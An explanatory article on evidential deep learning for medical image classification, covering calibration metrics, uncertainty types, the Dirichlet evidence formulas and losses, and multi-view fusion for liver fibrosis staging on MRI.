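# Evidential deep learning in medical image classification: liver fibrosis, mammograms and radiographs

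## What a diagnostic image classifier reports, and how its confidence is judged

Evidential deep learning trains a neural network to classify images so that one pass of an image through the network gives both a probability for each diagnosis and a measure of uncertainty. The method dates from 2018, and researchers have since tried it on several kinds of medical image, including MRI scans of the liver, mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and chest radiographs. If a classifier can mark its doubtful answers, a hospital can send those cases to a doctor and let the machine handle more of the rest. This fails when the classifier is confident but wrong, because nobody checks the answer. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, identifies this gap between stated probability and actual accuracy as a main obstacle to fully automatic diagnosis.

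### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of an ordinary image classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each class. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

p(i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

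Suppose a network that looks for cirrhosis, the end stage of liver scarring, produces a logit of 2 for "cirrhosis" and 0 for "no cirrhosis". The exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the probability of cirrhosis is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. The class with the highest probability becomes the answer, and researchers usually take that probability as the network's confidence.

The output has the form of a probability distribution, but as Penso points out, it need not match the true probabilities of the classes. This is partly because the usual training objective rewards a network for putting ever more probability on the correct label. The network can keep raising that probability long after it classifies nearly every training image correctly, so its confidence increases while its accuracy on new images stays the same.

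Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12 and 10 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and so do 2 and 0, or −8 and −10. Any information the overall size of the logits might have carried about the image is lost. The probabilities must also add up to one whatever the image shows, so the liver network, given a chest radiograph, will still divide all its probability between cirrhosis and no cirrhosis.

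### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the images for which its confidence is 0.8. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group the test images by confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The best possible ECE is zero.

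For example, a classifier labels 100 images. On 60 of them its mean confidence is 0.95 and it gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.80, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. On the other 40 its mean confidence is 0.65 and it gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60, so the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the images, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

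In both groups, mean confidence exceeds accuracy, so this classifier is over-confident. The ECE ignores the direction of the gap, so an under-confident classifier can score just as badly. If the 60 images had a mean confidence of 0.65 and the same accuracy of 0.80, their gap would still be 0.15. In a clinic, an over-confident classifier lets mistakes through, while an under-confident one sends a radiologist many cases that it had classified correctly.

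Some newer neural networks are under-confident, although researchers long treated over-confidence as normal. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares older and newer networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The newer ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly but was under-confident, with an ECE of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. On four biomedical datasets, however, networks that scan an image with small local filters, including ConvNeXt, had lower calibration error than the transformers.

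Medical image classifiers can also be under-confident, as Albzour and Lam (2026) found in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* when they trained two small networks to separate normal from abnormal cells in 917 cervical smear images. They used temperature scaling, which divides a trained classifier's logits by one number, the temperature, fitted on held-back images so that confidence matches accuracy. If the logits are 2 and 0, a temperature of 2 turns them into 1 and 0 and lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73, while a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.98. The fitted temperatures were 0.655 and 0.587, both below one, which means both networks had been under-confident. Scaling cut the better network's ECE from 0.053 to 0.025.

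How well the correction works depends on how closely the held-back images resemble those the network classifies later. When Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on clean photographs and tested on heavily corrupted ones, the correction left one network, EVA, worse calibrated, with an ECE 0.034 higher than without it.

Small differences in ECE may be due to chance. If a group has only a few images, its accuracy varies by chance, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier will show an error above zero. Albzour and Lam divided test sets of about 183 images into 15 groups, so a gap of 0.01 between two of their models is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

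A classifier can also have a low ECE and be useless. *MERIT* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an evidential method on a liver MRI dataset in which 381 of 703 patients had cirrhosis. A program that returned "cirrhosis" with 0.54 confidence for every patient, without reading the scan, would be right 54% of the time and have an ECE of almost zero.

### Ranking errors and noticing strange images

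That program cannot tell patients apart, an ability usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. If three patients with a disease score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.2, the diseased patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring all five would change the probabilities but leave the AUROC at 0.83. The AUROC also does not change just because a disease is more common in one dataset than in another, which is why Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, preferred it for comparing sets of labels with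 different rates of disease.

Researchers also use AUROC for other questions by changing what counts as a positive case. If the positives are the classifier's mistakes and the score is its uncertainty, AUROC measures how well uncertainty identifies errors. If the positives are out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those in the training set, it measures how well uncertainty identifies those images. A reported AUROC of 0.85 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which two groups the score was used to separate.

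Giving correct probabilities, ranking likely errors and detecting out-of-distribution images are separate abilities, and a method can improve one without affecting the others. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, showed the difference between the first two with a simulation. Two models give identical answers to 10,000 cases. The first model's confidence equals its true chance of being right, anywhere from 0 to 1. The second compresses the same values into the range from 0.9 to 1, keeping their order. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, yet both separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82. A hospital that referred the least confident half of cases would refer the same patients with either model, provided it set a suitable cut-off for each.

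When a classifier can refer cases to a person, its coverage is the share of cases it answers itself. At 80% coverage, it refers the 20% of cases on which it is least confident. Plotting the error rate among the answered cases against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under that curve is better. Albzour and Lam drew such curves for the better of their two networks and for the average of both networks' probabilities. Averaging reduced the area from 0.0045 to 0.0022 but raised the ECE from 0.025 to 0.034. The averaged model could answer 72.8% of the cases before its first mistake, compared with 18.3% for the single network.

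Those last two figures are fragile, because each depends on where one confident mistake falls. The smaller area is stronger evidence, since it appeared in all five splits of the data. But Bernhardt and colleagues caution that a more accurate model gets a lower curve of this kind even if it ranks its errors no better. Here the averaged model made 25 mistakes against 31, which can explain some of the halving but probably not most of it. It also missed more abnormal cells, 14 against 10, and the curve counts missed abnormalities and false alarms equally.

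A network may also meet out-of-distribution images, which differ from those it was trained on, such as a child's chest radiograph when it was trained on adults, or a mammogram from an unfamiliar machine. Good calibration and error ranking on ordinary test images give no assurance here, because the ordinary test contains no such images. In 2022 Bernhardt and colleagues tried nine confidence scores on six medical datasets. None of the more elaborate scores consistently beat the plain softmax probability at finding errors on ordinary images, even though several had done well on calibration or out-of-distribution images. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, attributed part of the confusion in the field to research groups using separate tests for the same goal. When they compared the methods across different causes of failure, the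 softmax score did best overall, which makes it a fair baseline for newer methods, including evidential deep learning.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier's prediction can be uncertain because the image or its label is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has not learned enough (epistemic uncertainty). More training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

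A hazy patch on a chest radiograph is a good example of aleatoric uncertainty. Infection, fluid and bleeding can all fill the air spaces of the lung and look much alike. The radiologist who settled disagreements between readers for Fytas and colleagues attributed many of them to the lack of clinical history. When two consultants read the same images for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, their Cohen's kappa was just 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Training on another hundred thousand radiographs would not make such an image less ambiguous. The patient's history might, so "irreducible" here means irreducible from the image alone.

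Epistemic uncertainty arises when a scan differs from the training data, as when a liver contains a large mass or shows signs of earlier surgery. Liu and colleagues excluded 126 of their 703 scans because a mass, an imaging artifact or past surgery left less than 90% of the liver area usable, and they trained on the rest. A network trained only on intact livers has little basis for classifying scans like the excluded ones. Adding such scans to the training set would reduce this uncertainty.

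A softmax probability near 0.5 could mean that the classes overlap or that the image is far from the training data, and a strange image can even produce a probability near 1. Denœux (2026) states in *Evidential Machine Learning* that classifiers that output only probabilities do not distinguish these two cases. Two common techniques try to tell them apart by comparing several predictions for the same image. A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty measure. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary. Both need several passes for every image, while an evidential network needs one.

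### The three tasks and their labels

All of these measures compare a classifier's answer with a label, so they inherit whatever is wrong with the label.

For liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue, the label comes from a pathologist. Liu and colleagues used tissue removed by biopsy or surgery within three months of the scan, graded from S1 (early scarring) to S4 (cirrhosis). The classifier usually has to separate either S4 from the milder stages or S1 from the more severe ones. *How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?* (2026), a benchmark from several hospitals, uses the same two tasks. Biopsy is the definitive test short of cirrhosis, but a needle sample represents only about 1/50,000 of the liver, according to Qadri's *Screening and diagnosis of liver disease in diabetes* (2026). *Biased Quantification of Rat Liver Fibrosis*, a meta-analysis that also reviews human biopsy,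 cites a finding that two neighbouring samples from the same lobe differ by at least one stage 41% of the time. Some of the classifier's apparent errors on this task must therefore come from biopsy sampling.

Mammograms have two sorts of label, one for breast density and one for cancer. Breast density is the proportion of the breast made up of fibrous and glandular tissue, which can hide tumours because both appear white. Radiologists commonly sort it by eye into four categories, from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense. They also grade suspicion of cancer, though some datasets record biopsy results instead. A suspicion grade is not interchangeable with a biopsy result, because many suspicious findings prove benign.

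Chest radiographs usually have the least direct labels. Large public collections such as CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR hold hundreds of thousands of images, too many to re-read, so their makers used software to extract findings from the radiologists' written reports. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) states that older rule-based extractors get up to 10% of labels wrong, and reports that a language model was 98% to 99% accurate on reports of collarbone, elbow and thumb X-rays.

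Better reading of reports solves only part of the problem, since a report and an image can disagree. Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label 650 chest images without seeing the reports, and label the reports without seeing the images. Of 794 findings marked present on the images, 469 (59%) were negative according to the reports. Of 618 findings marked present in the reports, 245 (40%) were negative on the images. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, had each of 1,000 radiographs reviewed by three chest radiologists, who were also shown findings that language models had extracted from the reports. In 61.9% of cases, at least two of the three did not fully agree with the list. That figure includes readers who agreed "mostly", and the sample favoured patients with several findings, so it overstates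 how often the labels are plainly wrong.

Penso found that calibration methods are more sensitive to label errors than training is. For example, suppose a classifier for a single finding has a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, but one label in ten is wrong at random. The classifier will agree with the labels in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of cases. It will therefore look over-confident by 0.09, and a temperature fitted to those labels would push its confidence below its true accuracy.

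## How an evidential classifier turns an image into evidence and uncertainty

An evidential classifier is an ordinary image network with a different last step and training objective. It treats each output as a non-negative amount of evidence for one class and uses the total to calculate uncertainty, whereas softmax ignores the overall size of the logits. A small total means high uncertainty, regardless of how it is divided among the classes.

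The method rests on Dempster–Shafer theory, which does not require all the probability to be divided among the possible answers. Cuzzolin traces the theory to a 1967 paper by Arthur Dempster, whose work Shafer (1976) reinterpreted in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. The theory can assign some "mass" to a single fibrosis stage and some to a group such as "S3 or S4", and Denœux describes the mass on the whole set of stages as residual ignorance. Jøsang built subjective logic on these ideas in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*. An opinion in this logic consists of a belief mass for each answer and an uncertainty mass, all adding up to one. An opinion about two answers corresponds to a Beta distribution, and an opinion about more than two corresponds to a Dirichlet distribution (Jøsang, 2016, *Subjective Logic*). In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy,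 Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) trained a neural network to produce such opinions about images.

### The computation

Sensoy and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative logits into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the evidence e_k for each class k. The rest is arithmetic. For K classes:

α_k = e_k + 1

S = α₁ + … + α_K

belief mass b_k = e_k / S

evidential uncertainty u = K / S

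probability p_k = α_k / S

S is the total evidence plus K, so the belief masses and u add up to one. The probability of class k also equals b_k + u/K, its belief mass plus an equal share of the uncertainty.

Suppose a network grades liver fibrosis from S1 (early scarring) to S4 (cirrhosis) and produces the following evidence for three scans.

| | Evidence for S1, S2, S3, S4 | S | u | Probability of S1, S2, S3, S4 |
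|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0, 1, 3, 12 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.65 |
| Scan B | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.24, 0.36 |
| Scan C | 0, 0, 8, 8 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 |

For scan A, adding one to each piece of evidence gives alphas of 1, 2, 4 and 13, which sum to 20. The belief masses are 0, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.60. They add up to 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 is the uncertainty, u.

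Scan B has the same four-to-one ratio of evidence between S4 and S3, but only one unit in total. Its u is 0.8 and its top probability is 0.36, not far above the 0.25 that each stage would get with no evidence.

Scan C has as much evidence as scan A, but it is divided equally between S3 and S4. Its u is also 0.2, even though the output does not show whether the patient has cirrhosis. A low u therefore does not mean a clear diagnosis, and a hospital that referred cases by u alone would treat scans A and C the same way.

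In subjective logic, *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) distinguishes vacuity, a lack of evidence, from dissonance, a conflict within the evidence. The u of an evidential classifier is vacuity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for dissonance that compares the belief masses in pairs. Dissonance rises as the masses become more equal, and is 0.80 for scan C, 0.28 for scan A and 0.08 for scan B. Few classifiers report dissonance, but the tie in scan C is also visible in the class probabilities.

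### What the Dirichlet distribution adds

The alphas are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which covers every possible way of dividing the probability among the classes. Its density at a particular set of class probabilities p is

D(p | α) = (1/B(α)) × p₁^(α₁−1) × … × p_K^(α_K−1)

where B(α) is a constant that makes the total come to one. If every alpha is 1, all the exponents are zero and the density is flat, so a cirrhosis probability of 0.9 with little left for the other stages is as likely as an even split. As evidence accumulates, the distribution narrows around its mean, α_k/S. The variance of each class probability is p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1). For scan A, the distribution puts the probability of cirrhosis at 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.10. For scan B, the figure is 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.20.

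Some researchers report this standard deviation as the uncertainty instead of u, as in *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of binary classifiers. Two predictions with the same u can have different standard deviations. With two classes, evidence of (18, 0) and evidence of (9, 9) both give u = 0.1, but the standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.11, because the standard deviation also increases as the probability approaches one half.

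Statisticians use the Dirichlet distribution for counts, so evidence can be read as a count of similar past cases. Evidence of (0, 1, 3, 12) is what a doctor would have after seeing 16 earlier livers just like this one, one at S2, three at S3 and 12 with cirrhosis. Gao and colleagues suggest that "observation" might be a better word than evidence. The comparison is limited because the network does not look up or count similar cases. It learns to produce numbers that lower the training loss, and whether those numbers behave like real counts is disputed.

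The method also distinguishes the three pairs of logits that softmax gave the same probability, 0.88. With ReLU evidence, logits of 12 and 10 give the first class a probability of 0.54 and u = 0.08, because there is plenty of evidence for both classes. Logits of 2 and 0 give 0.75 and u = 0.5. Logits of −8 and −10 give no evidence, so the probability is 0.5 and u = 1.

In the lecture *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning* (2021), Şensoy, the first author of the 2018 paper, makes a similar point with a classifier of cats, foxes and fossas (cat-like animals from Madagascar). Evidence of (9, 9, 9) and evidence of (0, 0, 0) both give each animal a probability of one third. Şensoy calls the first case aleatoric uncertainty, with u = 0.1, and the second epistemic, with u = 1.

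The value of u also depends on the number of classes. To reach u = 0.2, a network needs 8 units of evidence with two classes, 16 with four and 40 with ten. A u of 0.2 therefore reflects less evidence in a two-class cirrhosis classifier than in one that grades all four stages.

### Why little evidence forces a cautious answer

The probability of a class is b_k + u/K. All the belief masses together come to 1 − u, so no single one can be larger than that. It follows that

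highest possible probability = (1 − u) + u/K = 1 − u(K − 1)/K

With four stages, no stage can have a probability above 0.40 when u = 0.8, or above 0.85 when u = 0.2. Scan B's highest probability, 0.36, is close to the 0.40 limit. With two classes the limit is 1 − u/2, which is 0.60 when u = 0.8.

An evidential network can give a probability close to 1 only if it also produces a lot of evidence, a limit that softmax does not have. A probability of 0.95 requires at least 18 units of evidence with two classes and 56 with four.

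The limit can also make a network badly under-confident. Suppose a two-class network is right 95% of the time but typically produces only two units of evidence per image. Its u is then 0.5, so its confidence cannot exceed 0.75. Good calibration therefore depends on the amount of evidence as well as its division between the classes. A low u allows a high probability but does not guarantee one, as scan C shows.

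### Two choices inside the formulas

The "+1" in α_k = e_k + 1 is a choice. The general formula in subjective logic is α_k = e_k + a_k × W, where the base rate a_k is the probability of class k before any evidence arrives and W is a weight. Sensoy and colleagues set every base rate to 1/K and W to K, so a_k × W = 1. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) describes the general rule for turning an opinion into probabilities in subjective logic, which divides the uncertainty mass u among the classes according to their base rates, so that p_k = b_k + a_k × u.

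The uncertainty and the class probabilities both depend on W. With W = 1 instead of 4, the same evidence for scan B gives u = 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the probability of cirrhosis rises from 0.36 to 0.53. Gao and colleagues describe a version called R-EDL in which W is a setting to tune.

For liver MRI, Liu and colleagues kept W equal to the number of classes but set the base rates to each class's share of the patients. In their dataset, 548 of 703 patients had fibrosis of stage S2 or worse, so a scan with no evidence would get a 0.78 probability of S2 or worse while u was 1. This may be a sensible guess about a patient from that hospital, but a reader who saw only the 0.78 would not know that the scan had contributed nothing to it. The limit on the top probability is also looser for common classes. An advantage is that a hospital with a different mix of patients can change the base rates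 without retraining the network.

The other choice is the function that makes the evidence non-negative. With ReLU, when all the logits for an image are negative, the evidence is zero and small changes to the logits leave it at zero, so the network can't learn from that image. Gao and colleagues report a comparison in which softplus, log(1 + e^z), did better than ReLU, and the plain exponential, e^z, did best. Softplus is always positive, but close to zero for very negative logits and close to the logit itself for large positive ones. Most recent work uses softplus or the exponential, and both Liu and colleagues and *Calibrated and uncertain?* use softplus.

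The functions produce very different amounts of evidence from the same logits. Logits of 5 and 0 give u = 0.26 with softplus and u = 0.01 with the exponential. The exponential does not necessarily give lower uncertainty in practice, because a network learns different logits depending on which function it trains with. A cut-off such as "refer if u is above 0.3" therefore has to be set separately for each trained network.

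### How the network learns to produce evidence

Training images are labeled with the correct class but not with how much evidence they contain. The network has to learn how much evidence to assign from the class labels alone, so the design of the loss, the number that training is meant to minimize, matters a lot.

Sensoy and colleagues took the squared error between the label and the class probabilities and averaged it over the whole Dirichlet distribution. The average has a simple form:

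loss = Σ (y_k − p_k)² + Σ p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)

Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and each sum runs over all K classes. The first sum measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the label. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence grows.

If scan A's true stage is S4, the fit term is 0.175 and the variance term is 0.025, for a loss of 0.20. If the true stage is S3, the fit term rises to 1.075 and the loss to 1.10. A network that produced no evidence for the scan would have a loss of 0.90 whichever stage was correct, which is lower than the loss for this confident mistake but much higher than the loss for the correct answer.

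Sensoy and colleagues proved three properties of this loss. The fit term falls when the correct class gains evidence or when the wrong class with the most evidence loses some. The variance term is always smaller than the fit term, so fitting the labels takes priority. Minimising the variance term still encourages large amounts of evidence, and according to Gao and colleagues, R-EDL removes this term to reduce over-confidence.

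#### The penalty on misleading evidence

With only these two terms, the network can still produce evidence for the wrong class. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a large circle is good evidence for a zero but also appears in some sixes. If such sixes are rare in the training set, reducing the evidence from circles would worsen the fit on many zeros and improve it on only a few sixes, so the network may keep producing evidence for "zero" on those sixes. The same could happen with liver images, where an uneven surface is a sign of fibrosis that can appear before cirrhosis. If the training set contains few S3 livers with a very uneven surface, the network may keep producing strong evidence for S4 on such livers.

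Sensoy and colleagues wanted the total evidence to shrink towards zero on images the network cannot classify correctly. They added a third term, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical:

penalty = λ × KL( D(p | α̃) ‖ D(p | 1, …, 1) )

The first distribution is the network's own Dirichlet with the evidence for the correct class removed, so α̃ equals 1 for the correct class and α_k for every other class. The second is the flat Dirichlet, which has no evidence for any class. As a result, only evidence for wrong classes adds to the penalty.

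The penalty leaves out the correct class's evidence because including it would make training work against correct evidence. For example, if a scan's true stage is S4 and the network produces evidence of (0, 0, 0, 16), the fit and variance terms add up to only 0.04. If the S4 evidence stayed in the penalty, the KL divergence would be 4.20, and the network could lower its loss to 0.90 by producing no evidence at all. With that evidence removed, all the alphas in the penalty are 1 and the penalty is zero.

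For scan A, whose true stage is S4, the four units of evidence for S2 and S3 produce a penalty of 1.07. If the true stage were S3, the 12 units for S4 would become misleading evidence and the penalty would rise to 3.18, about three times the rest of the loss.

*Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment* (Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues, 2020) prints a two-class version of the formula that keeps the evidence for the correct class and removes the evidence for the wrong one. This contradicts the paper's stated aim of penalising only what does not help the fit, so it is probably a misprint. Anyone writing code from the paper would need to reverse it.

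#### Why the penalty starts small

The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the 2018 paper, λ = min(1, t/10), where t is the epoch number and an epoch is one full pass through the training data, so the penalty reaches full strength at the tenth epoch.

An untrained network misclassifies most images and produces evidence for the wrong classes on almost all of them. With a full penalty from the start, the quickest way to lower the loss would be to produce no evidence, and the network might never learn to classify images it could have handled later. Even scan A, which is classified correctly but has some stray evidence for S2 and S3, has a total loss of 1.27 under the full penalty, compared with 0.90 for producing no evidence. A weak early penalty gives the network time to find useful patterns first. Other studies raise the penalty more slowly. Liu and colleagues raised λ steadily from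 0 to 1 over 500 epochs of training, and Ghesu and colleagues started at 0.1 and increased it gradually.

At full strength, the penalty also changes how the network handles ambiguous images. Suppose some scans look identical, but half are S3 and half are S4. Evidence of (0, 0, 8, 8), as in scan C, would describe them well, but its total loss is 3.23 because the eight units for the incorrect stage always count as misleading. If the two stages get equal evidence, the loss is lowest at about a quarter of a unit each, where u is 0.89. The full penalty therefore pushes the network to give ambiguous scans little evidence and a high u, however many similar scans it has seen. This bears on whether u separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

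#### The digamma version

Sensoy and colleagues also derived a loss from cross-entropy, the usual objective for training a softmax classifier, by averaging it over the Dirichlet distribution in the same way:

loss = ψ(S) − ψ(α_c)

where c is the correct class and ψ is the digamma function, the slope of the logarithm of the gamma function. For whole numbers, the difference between two digamma values is a short sum of fractions. With scan A and a true stage of S4, ψ(20) − ψ(13) is 1/13 + 1/14 + … + 1/19, or 0.44. Producing no evidence gives ψ(4) − ψ(1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83.

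The two losses differ most when the network is badly wrong. If scan A's true stage were S1, for which the network found no evidence, the squared-error loss would be 1.40 and the digamma loss 3.55. The fit term in the squared-error loss cannot exceed 2, but the digamma loss keeps growing as the network adds evidence for the wrong classes. A third version replaces ψ with the logarithm, which makes it ordinary cross-entropy applied to p_c.

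Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error because, in their experiments, the other two versions produced excessively high belief masses and trained less stably. They left the explanation to later work. Gao and colleagues also say that results tend to favour squared error. Liu and colleagues, however, used the digamma version for liver fibrosis, with the same kind of penalty added.

### Two classes, and images with several findings

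With two classes, the Dirichlet distribution becomes a Beta distribution. Ghesu and colleagues write its parameters as α = e⁺ + 1 and β = e⁻ + 1, where e⁺ is the evidence that a finding is present and e⁻ is the evidence that it is absent. The probability that the finding is present is α/(α + β), and the uncertainty u is 2/(α + β). The loss is the same as before, with K = 2.

Treating each finding as a separate yes-or-no question suits chest radiographs, because one image can show several findings at once. Each finding then has its own evidence and its own uncertainty, u. Fibrosis stages exclude one another, so their probabilities should add up to one. But an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs often occur together, and if they were classes in one Dirichlet distribution, evidence for the fluid would lower the probability of the enlarged heart.

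For example, a network might produce evidence of (17, 1) for fluid, (8, 8) for an enlarged heart and (0.5, 0.5) for a nodule. The probability of fluid is 0.90, with u = 0.10. The enlarged heart and the nodule both have a probability of 0.50, but u is 0.11 for the heart and 0.67 for the nodule. Ghesu and colleagues point out that a near-chance probability can come with low uncertainty when the classes overlap. A heart on the border of normal size might be such a case, and a better image might not settle it. Another image or more training data might make the nodule clear.

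### The 2018 experiments

The method lost little or no accuracy in Sensoy and colleagues' tests, which used small, non-medical images and a version of LeNet, a simple network. On handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the evidential network classified 99.3% of test images correctly, compared with 99.4% for softmax. On five categories of CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, its accuracy was 83%, compared with 76% for softmax, 84% for Monte Carlo dropout and 79% for a deep ensemble.

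They then tested the digit network on letters and the photograph network on the five CIFAR10 categories it had not seen in training. No answer could be right, so a good method should spread its probability evenly. The evidential network came much closer to an even spread than the softmax network, dropout, the ensemble or several Bayesian networks (which treat the network's internal weights as uncertain). They also rotated a handwritten 1 gradually through 180 degrees. The softmax network classified it with high probability as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees.

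The last test used adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a network fail. On the altered digits, dropout kept the highest accuracy but was confident in its wrong answers. The evidential network was less accurate but assigned high uncertainty to its mistakes. The comparison left out the deep ensemble because its training already included adversarial images.

These results were strong for 2018, but they revealed little about u itself. The other methods have no u, so the comparisons used entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and therefore tested the evidential network's probabilities instead. A network that is cautious about everything would also do well when every test image is strange, and the paper doesn't report calibration error, which would reveal excess caution on ordinary images.

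Gao and colleagues cite a later study that found a weakness in the main claim. The original method became less confident on difficult images near the boundary between classes but stayed highly confident on out-of-distribution images. Several groups have responded by adding out-of-distribution images to the training set and teaching the network to produce little evidence for them. This works when developers can predict what kinds of unusual images the network will receive, which may not be possible in a hospital.

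An older family of evidential classifiers, which Denœux has developed since 2000, learns a set of typical examples, called prototypes, and computes evidence from the distance between a new image and each prototype. If an image is far from every prototype, the network assigns nearly all the mass to the whole set of classes, which represents ignorance. Sensoy and colleagues' design doesn't use these distances, so it has to learn during training to assign low evidence to unusual images. Prototypes don't fully solve the problem of unfamiliar images in a deep network, because the distance is between learned features, and an unusual scan can have features close to those of a typical one.

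### One pass through the network

Much of the method's appeal is that it needs only a single pass through the network, followed by a few additions and divisions. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout need several passes, and the difference matters more when a classifier processes many parts of each scan. Liu and colleagues used nine overlapping patches from each liver image plus the whole liver region, which takes ten passes per patient, compared with fifty for a five-member ensemble.

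Developers can adapt an existing image classifier by replacing the softmax step and training it with the new loss, which helps explain why the method spread quickly to medicine. *Survey of trustworthy medical image analysis methods based on evidential deep learning* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the medical versions that followed.

Using a single evidential network has two drawbacks. First, the standard method must be applied during training, whereas temperature scaling can adjust the confidence of a classifier that a hospital already owns. Second, the uncertainty comes from the same network as the diagnosis. In an ensemble, other members can disagree when one is wrong, but if a single evidential network learns to produce strong evidence from a misleading pattern, both the probability and u will be wrong.

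## Liver fibrosis staging on MRI: evidence combined from several views

Fibrosis makes the liver's surface uneven, widens the fissures between its lobes, and changes the proportions of the left and right lobes. A network given one small patch of a scan can miss these signs, while one given the whole abdominal image has to handle the liver's irregular shape and the organs around it. *A Reliable and Interpretable Framework of Multi-view Learning for Liver Fibrosis Staging* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) classifies several patches of each liver separately and uses the evidential uncertainty of each patch to set how much it counts. MERIT (Liu and colleagues, *Medical Image Analysis*, 2025) is an extended version from much the same group. It covers about twice as many patients, uses two rules for combining views instead of one, and corrects for unequal numbers of patients per stage.

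### Ten opinions from one scan

MERIT uses a single slice of each patient's MRI scan, the one with the largest area of liver. The slice comes from the hepatobiliary phase, about 20 minutes after an injection of gadoxetic acid, a contrast agent that liver cells absorb. Software finds the liver and cuts out a square centred on it, 160 by 160 pixels or about 24 centimetres across. A window of 96 by 96 pixels then moves over the square in steps of 32 pixels, which gives nine overlapping patches in a three-by-three grid. The whole square is the tenth view.

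ResNet34, a widely used network that scans an image with small filters, processes the patches. A transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image, processes the whole square. Transformers usually need far more than a few hundred training images, so Liu and colleagues modified theirs to give more weight to relations between neighbouring pixels.

Each view yields evidence for two classes, such as "cirrhosis" and "no cirrhosis", and the formulas in the previous section turn that evidence into an opinion. The training loss has a term for each of the ten opinions and another for the combined opinion, so the model learns to classify the liver from each view alone as well as from all the views together.

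### Two rules for combining opinions

Cumulative fusion adds up the evidence. If one patch yields 3 units for cirrhosis and another yields 5, the combined opinion has 8. For two views with belief masses b and b′ and uncertainties u and u′, the same rule reads

combined b_k = (b_k u′ + b′_k u) / (u + u′ − u u′)

combined u = u u′ / (u + u′ − u u′)

Belief constraint fusion is another name for Dempster's rule, the original way of combining sources in Dempster–Shafer theory:

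combined b_k = (b_k b′_k + b_k u′ + b′_k u) / C

combined u = u u′ / C

Here a class gains belief when both views support it, or when one supports it and the other is undecided. The rule discards the mass that the two views place on different classes, then divides by the remaining mass, C, so that the total is one again.

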